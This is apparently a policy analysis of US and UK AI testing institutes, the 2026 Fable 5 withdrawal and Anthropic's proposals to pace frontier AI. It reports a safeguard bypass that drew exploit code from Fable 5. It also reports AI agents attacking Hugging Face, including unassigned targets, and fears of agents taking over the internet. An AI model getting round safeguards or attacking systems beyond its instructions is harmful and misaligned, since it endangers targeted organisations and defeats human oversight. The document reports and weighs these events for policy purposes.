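For someone who expects human-level AI by 2028, the institutes are useful because they let governments examine powerful models before the public has them. If a new model could do most of a company's research, officials might find out while they still had time to respond. This person will care most about how quickly the institutes get access to unreleased models, and will worry that neither institute can stop a release.

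A testing institute's warning about this year's models is worth much less to someone who expects human-level AI in 2050. That person benefits more from the institute's staff, who know how to measure AI, and its record of how AI's abilities have changed. Both take years to build and are easy to lose. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 might tolerate that if the right officials still read the results, but for someone who expects it in 2050, the decision removes much of the record that later researchers would need.

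Someone concerned only with cyberattacks doesn't need an opinion about human-level AI. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its testers look for ways criminals could get past a model's safeguards. Someone concerned with chemical weapons can point to DualChem, a test of the risks from AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale AI developed the test with CAISSI and released it in October.

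Businesses that want common technical standards also have a reason to support the American institute. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, describes the institute's initiative on standards for AI agents, which should help firms adopt agents securely and use them together. The institute has also worked on evaluation methods with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government.

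These people agree that the institutes should exist, but they would spend the money differently. A $10 million budget can't fund all of their priorities well. If half the staff write standards for agents, fewer can look for signs that a model could automate AI research. The person with a 2028 forecast could therefore get a testing institute that doesn't test what they want it to.

### What kept the institutes open

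The best evidence that broad support helps comes from Congress. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute will eventually need closer to $100 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the committee's leading Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported that figure. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also said CAISI could use more money, and OpenAI asked policymakers to provide it. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

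Hardly any of this support seems to rest on forecasts of human-level AI. Obernolte argued that CAISI's work was urgent because an OpenAI model had just attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kratsios talked about how hard it is to recruit testers who could earn much more in industry. People can accept both arguments whatever they think about when human-level AI will arrive, even if they have never considered the question.

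Like the government's AI testing institute, the testing and reporting requirements in Biden's 2023 order would have been useful whether human-level AI came in 2028 or 2050. Trump cancelled the requirements, according to the law firm Linklaters, but kept the institute. Cost to industry doesn't explain the difference very well, since companies could have met the proposed reporting rule very cheaply. A more likely explanation is that the administration had promised to free companies from regulation, and the requirements were compulsory while the institute's testing was voluntary.

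Companies also had reasons to cooperate. They got free testing from people with security clearances, a single office to deal with in Washington, and an argument that compulsory testing is unnecessary. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact, which gave companies another reason to want it kept open.

National security probably did more than low cost to keep the institutes open. When ministers in Britain and the United States turned against the word "safety", they could cite "security" as a reason to keep many of the same experts. Britain went further in September 2025 by choosing a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, its communications intelligence agency, as its institute's interim director. Low cost may have helped the American institute, CAISI, since abolishing it would have saved only $10 million a year. Cost explains less in Britain, where the institute is about eight times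 as expensive and has also survived.

Breadth may still have helped indirectly. People who can design good tests of AI models can check whether a model helps with cyberattacks this year and look for signs of automated research next year. This general skill is useful on many timelines, and it also makes them easy to redirect when a new government has different priorities. But both institutes survived, so there is no failed one to compare them with. A government might also have found a small team of experts useful even if nobody outside it had cared.

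People worried about biased decisions had a reason to support the British institute in 2023 and much less reason after Kyle's announcement. Most of the work that ministers dropped was about harms that AI was already causing, so people with those concerns lost more than people worried about powerful future systems. In the United States, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating AI as a national security matter overshadows its risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

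The American institute has also struggled to keep its leaders and its independence. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of hostility toward Burns's former employer, Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, leaving Arvind Raman as acting director. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan for three senior officials to work under Kratsios and the national cyber director. Some people think the move could bring the testers more money and influence, while critics fear the White House will suppress findings that embarrass the industry.

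### The June 2026 order on early access

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that invited AI companies to show their most powerful models to the government before release. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* links the order to concern about models that can find long-overlooked flaws in important software. In April Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos, only to selected partners, so they could strengthen their defences before hackers got access to a similar one.

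*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design a two-part system. The first part is a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these tests to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The second part is a voluntary agreement under which companies can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this system as the basis for compulsory licensing.

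This part of the order doesn't mention CAISI. The officials in charge only had to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST. The emphasis on security that helped CAISI survive therefore also gave the NSA a strong claim to the most important part of CAISI's work. If the main question is whether a model could break into military computers, an intelligence agency can reasonably argue that it should do the testing.

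Trump had nearly signed a similar order in late May but postponed it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, lobbied against it overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said he didn't want anything to threaten the American lead over China. A leaked draft had allowed 90 days of early access, and the final order reduced that to 30.

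The episode shows a danger in relying on supporters who expect human-level AI soon, because opponents could attack a modest measure by associating it with people who fear an AI catastrophe. The order still passed within two weeks, mostly intact, probably because officials who worried about hackers could defend it without sharing that fear.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days later the government used a much stronger power. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of these safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about another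 matter, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

The next day the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone. It restored Mythos 5 for some American organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the following day.

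Accounts conflict on how much warning Anthropic received. Nolan reports that the company got a 90-minute deadline with no earlier notice of a national security concern. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Sacks wrote that the government acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown* reports.

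The government's stated case was about what people could do with Fable 5 that week and didn't depend on when human-level AI might arrive. Mythos models were already very good at finding software flaws, and the Amazon report suggested that Fable 5's safeguards might not contain this ability. Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had used the same method, though Anthropic disputed this and said nobody from the White House had raised it with the company.

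The demonstration itself was much less alarming. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But if the results are right, the Amazon report revealed a fault in the safeguards but no new danger to the public.

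Political hostility may also have influenced the decision. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract for months. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the result as an arbitrary licensing system that acts after the fact. But Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so hostility can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's restricted release lasted about two weeks, and its customers didn't lose a model they were already using.

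### What testing could have added

Testers can help in such a case by reproducing the bypass, giving the same task to weaker models that anyone can already use, and then checking whether the bypass works for more dangerous tasks. Anthropic has since proposed rating bypasses in a similar way, by how much extra ability they give the user, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they take, and how easily other people could discover them.

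Test results can change whether an official should withdraw a model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that withdrawing a harmless model does 10 units of harm and leaving a dangerous one available does 90. The official should then withdraw the model if the chance that it is dangerous is above 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. Before any tests, the official might put that chance at 20% and withdraw the model. If testers then find that weaker models can do the same things, the official might lower the estimate to 5% and leave the model available. Kokotajlo and Erdil could agree on this decision despite their different timelines, because it concerns a model that already exists.

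CAISI had the staff to do this work, and it seems to have tested the model days before the withdrawal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions testing by the American government and the British institute in the weeks before launch, when nobody found a method that broadly defeated the safeguards. Yet CAISI had only a small part in the decision to withdraw the models, and Jassy's conversation with Bessent seems to have had more effect than the government's own experts.

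Testing may have mattered more in bringing the models back. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also refused more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after this change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That would have made it easier for officials to lift the controls. But Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were also pressing the Commerce Department to restore access, so the tests may only have supported a decision that politicians already wanted. If the earlier safeguards were that strong, the technical case for withdrawing the models was always weak. CAISI hasn't published its results, so outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of them.

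The government has released little about how it will handle the next case. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished the voluntary system in August without publishing it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), policy consultant Michelle De Mooy agrees that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but wants officials to publish the level of ability that triggers a review, even if the tests themselves stay classified. Export rules have long used public thresholds of this kind for encryption strength and chip speed. A public threshold would also work like an if-then commitment, and outsiders could check whether officials had followed it.

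Secrecy creates a particular problem for Britain. Its institute has more money and staff than the American one, but most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies. The June ban applied to foreign nationals everywhere, which appeared to include British testers. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the unpublished framework leaves unclear, including whether companies may share models with foreign governments. If they may not, Britain could keep paying for its institute and still lose early access to the most important models.

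## How Anthropic's policy proposals changed between 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, faced much the same choice as the committee of nine. He wrote in *Import AI 405* that he expected powerful AI to arrive soon, probably before the US presidential term ended in January 2029. But he thought everything he had advocated so far would be useful whether it came in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He wanted outside organisations that could measure and evaluate AI, governments that tracked its effects on the economy, more chip factories and power stations, and better security at the leading AI companies.

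Clark called these "no regret" actions. But he increasingly worried that people with very short timelines were right, and that powerful systems might arrive in late 2026 or 2027. He thought these actions would almost certainly be inadequate if that happened.

### The measures Clark hesitated to propose

He considered three stronger measures. One was for a company to tighten its security until hackers and disloyal employees were much less likely to do damage, but this would make work extremely unpleasant for its staff. If AI then took longer than expected, the company would have slowed its progress for little benefit and might abandon the precautions. Another was for a government to require outside testing before every release, which would be expensive and might provoke a backlash like the one against SB 1047.

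People at AI companies could also warn loudly about particular misuses of AI, perhaps by demonstrating them. But politicians might ignore the next warning if the misuse never happened, and demonstrating a misuse that was possible might give somebody the idea of trying it.

Clark's no-regret actions also included milder forms of security and testing. A measure that demands little can be worth taking on any timeline, but as it gets stricter, its value can come to depend on when human-level AI arrives. A company's support for testing is therefore not very informative unless the company specifies how strict the testing should be.

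Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the rules it recommends. It uses enormous computing power, so more chip factories and power stations would help its business, while compulsory testing and extreme security would slow it down and cost it money. Clark's reasons could still be good, but they supported the measures that were easiest for his employer.

### Did caution keep politicians in the dark?

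Critics in the AI safety community thought this caution was wrong for a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe. They argued that the best way to stop companies from racing was to make politicians understand the dangers that many of Anthropic's staff feared. A legislator who heard only about evaluation and electricity would have little reason to suspect that anyone inside the company expected a crisis within two years, and might therefore reject urgent measures.

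Others replied that the critics had quoted Clark out of context. He was arguing that he might need to take the drastic measures more seriously, and he wanted to be more open about his forecast. He hesitated mainly over what to ask for. A company can say that powerful AI is probably two years away and still propose only measures that people with long timelines would accept.

In June 2025, Amodei wrote a newspaper article opposing a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reports that he believed AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. But according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he asked only for a federal standard requiring developers of powerful models to adopt testing policies and publish their plans for reducing serious risks, as the leading companies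 already did.

The article stated Anthropic's forecast openly, but a legislator might still have wondered how seriously to take it, since the company was asking for very little given the enormous change it predicted.

A frank forecast can win votes, but listeners may discount a warning from a company that sells the technology. The committee's halting power was one vote short of a two-thirds majority, and a warning from people who had seen unreleased models might have won that vote. In May 2025, however, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said that fears about superintelligence and job losses were legitimate but that people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He also suspected that Anthropic had an agenda.

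### From transparency to blocking releases

In January 2026, Amodei tried to map the dangers ahead and begin a plan for dealing with them in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Lockwood's notes on the essay quote Amodei's estimate that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. Amodei still considered even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on.

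By June Amodei had concluded that transparency was no longer enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains why Anthropic had asked for so little until then. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might eventually escape human control or help people make biological weapons, but it didn't know exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. Early rules might have imposed pointless duties while missing the worst risks. Most policymakers also saw AI as a fairly ordinary technology and didn't want strict regulation. Anthropic therefore supported measures that kept options open, such as SB 53, which Amodei says felt like all that was possible.

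Clark had worried about acting on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. By Amodei's explanation, legislators might not have known what to require even with a correct forecast.

He now wanted governments to regulate the most advanced AI much as they regulate aircraft. Outside testers would check each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model presented an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release.

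According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's accompanying framework would apply only to developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developers would also have to either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator.

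Fifteen months earlier, Clark had treated compulsory testing as a bet on short timelines. Invented figures show how testing could become robust without anyone changing their forecast. Suppose it costs 15 and is worth 60 under short timelines. In 2025, when models seemed less dangerous, it might have been worth only 5 under long timelines, so the threshold probability of short timelines would have been 10/55, or 18%. But once a model can find serious flaws in the software of banks and power companies, testing prevents harm this year, regardless of when human-level AI arrives. If that raises its value under long timelines to 20, the benefit exceeds the cost in both cases, and every committee member should support it.

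Amadori, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, objected that Amodei's June plan restricted the deployment of powerful AI rather than its development. In his view, people will survive superintelligence only if governments restrict development worldwide. A power over releases wouldn't necessarily stop a company from training a dangerous system and using it for its own research.

### More than a thousand employees ask for a way to slow down

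On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the world might have to pace AI development while society strengthened its defences.

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei and staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

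CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the employees' open letter as a call to slow down immediately, but Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. Such a request is much easier to sign, even for someone who doubts that AI will greatly accelerate its own development. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company and placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

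The think tank IFP also supports some preparation. It finds good evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but is much less certain how far this would accelerate AI or how dangerous the result would be. In its report, IFP argues that preparation is useful even if AI isn't catastrophic, because public anger over AI may lead unprepared governments to pass badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. It also warns that "pacing" could refer to many different policies, so the many signatories may have agreed on less than it appears.

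On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the letter, arguing that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

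Amodei also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers couldn't have learned much from them about controlling advanced AI. By 2026, he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger because researchers had so much more to study.

Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI, who all run competitors of Anthropic, agreed with the call, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump rejected it two days later and called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

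### Which of the November proposals depend on short timelines

On 30 November, Amodei turned his September plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't sort his proposals by how much they depend on timelines, but their benefits and drawbacks suggest the following division.

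| Proposal | Main benefit if human-level AI comes soon | Main effect if it takes decades | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training or internal use | Early notice of a dangerous system | A long record of which risks proved real | Robust |
| Compulsory outside testing | A check on abilities that could cause a disaster | Protection from cyberattacks and other present dangers | Robust, if the tests stay affordable |
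| Evaluators inside companies | Outsiders who can watch automated research | Supervision similar to that of banks | Robust |
| Power to block risky training | A lawful way to stop a reckless project | Little benefit, with some risk of misuse | Timeline-contingent |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | More time for people to test and understand each model | Slower research for little extra safety | Timeline-contingent |

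Evaluators are most valuable if human-level AI arrives soon, but they are still worthwhile if it arrives later, because a small team costs little compared with the companies it watches and can also check ordinary security.

The power to block training resembles the committee's halting power, but Amodei's version has more safeguards, including a well-defined process for such decisions. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that an agency such as CAISSI would set capability thresholds, and companies could cross them only if their safety measures had improved enough. Amodei doesn't propose specific thresholds. If AI never reached them, the power would do little harm, much like the committee's dormant law. He would also let the government block commercial releases, and the case for that power depends less on when human-level AI arrives, because present models can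 already help with cyberattacks.

The waiting period is a response to AI that improves AI. If progress is slow, few models will be powerful enough to trigger it, and keeping them out of research for three months will do little harm. The wait would do the most harm if AI made research much faster but the acceleration never became uncontrollable. Someone who agrees with Erdil that a runaway acceleration is unlikely could therefore oppose the wait even if they expected steady progress.

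Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months. It would delay AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, and the assumption about small improvements is generous, because Amodei would apply the wait only to significantly more capable models.

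Lifland supports the two-month wait but considers it much too short. The AI Futures Project would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because it expects making superintelligence safe to take many years. If that is right, the wait would make little difference unless governments used it to agree on stronger measures.

### The charge of regulatory capture

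In October 2025, when Anthropic was asking for little more than transparency, Sacks accused the company of using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the officials or rules meant to restrain it.

David Sacks developed the argument in a September 2026 post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down. He thought their lead was so large that they needed nobody's permission, and that they already had good reason to be careful because victims of a serious cyberattack could sue them. He accused them of seeking an exemption from competition law and of wanting evaluators with ties to Anthropic's investors to police the two companies' rivals.

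Sacks's advice works only if both companies trust each other and nobody else can catch up. Each company may prefer that everyone slow down, but it could lose customers and influence if it slowed down alone. Amodei's rules would solve that problem by binding every leading company. Because they would also restrain Anthropic's competitors, they could help Anthropic as well as reduce danger.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds the familiar objection that audits favour large companies over start-ups, but Anthropic's June framework would exempt companies below its thresholds for revenue and research spending. The column also complains that Amodei hadn't mentioned liability. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei said in November that obeying AI laws shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

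Sacks's doubts about who would do the evaluating are harder to answer. METR might judge Anthropic fairly, but Anthropic's rivals would have reason to distrust a system that depended on one organisation with ties to Anthropic's investors. Congress could reduce the problem by using government testers or licensing several organisations and publishing their financial interests.

### Forecasts, evidence or politics?

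Anthropic's leaders started asking for more because less time remained before the dates they had forecast, not because they expected AI sooner. In March 2025, Clark was worried about late 2026 or 2027. Amodei forecast mid-2027 in June 2025, 2027 or early 2028 in January 2026, and some time between mid-2027 and mid-2028 in his June 2026 essay. The dates hardly moved, though the milestones differed slightly.

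The evidence of danger changed much more. In June, Amodei's main example was Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws. In September he added the Hugging Face incident and the faster pace of research. Outsiders could judge the Hugging Face attack without trusting a forecast from Anthropic, since it had happened to another company and involved a competitor's agents.

Politics changed at the same time. In June Amodei noted that more policymakers were willing to act, and that Trump's order on early access had given the government a slightly larger role. The Democrats' victory in November may explain why he followed his call to slow down with an outline for legislation, but it can't explain the call itself, which came almost two months earlier. Anthropic could also hope that its requests would have more effect than in 2025.

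These explanations are hard to separate because the same incidents frightened both Anthropic and the politicians. The evidence seems to be the most important of them. It made testing worthwhile even under long timelines, and it gave politicians a reason to act that didn't depend on human-level AI. The acceleration is the most likely cause of the waiting period, since the other incidents could have justified stricter testing without any limit on AI research.

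Commercial motives don't explain the change very well, though they may have affected its timing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the new essay, and rose on the day the essay appeared. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches points out that the company had already told investors in an October filing that it was delaying training its next model. The company described the delay as a business risk in the filing and as an example for others to follow in the essay. The blog adds that outsiders can't check when the training would otherwise have begun.

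### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of the five proposals was federal law by early December, but Anthropic had begun to follow parts of them voluntarily. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers had worked inside the company since mid-October with access similar to employees'. OpenAI made the same commitment in September. Mowshowitz writes that in practice the companies have given evaluators less than full access to protect their trade secrets.

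Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, to January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models as well. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Lifland estimates that this wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks, and that postponing the training would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

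Several bills in Congress overlap with the proposals. The Frontier Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to a Reuters report cited in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), senators from both parties were also negotiating a power to block unsafe releases, and companies could challenge those blocks in court.

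In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts the votes such bills would need. Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January. Ending a filibuster, which can delay a vote indefinitely, takes 60 senators, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 representatives and 67 senators. Wiblin thinks it would be hard for a strong bill to get that many votes, but he sees signs that whistleblower protections, incident reports and perhaps even kill switches could. He cites a poll in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted AI safety rules even if they slowed development.

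Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost much support by asking for more. The leaders of its main competitors backed the September call, and Amodei says a White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. By December, OpenAI's leaders were saying that companies should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture, but he had made the same charge when Anthropic wanted only transparency. The administration was also hostile to Anthropic before it forced the company to withdraw two models in June, so Trump's opposition is poor evidence that stronger proposals turned him against the company.

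Many people with short timelines were still dissatisfied. In September Representative Ro Khanna told Amodei he hadn't gone nearly far enough and called for a ban on self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently.

Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, agreed with many of the November proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports his claim that the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei's November essay called for a broader power to block models and for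 letting states pass stricter laws. Bullock suggested that somebody write the bill Amodei had described and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
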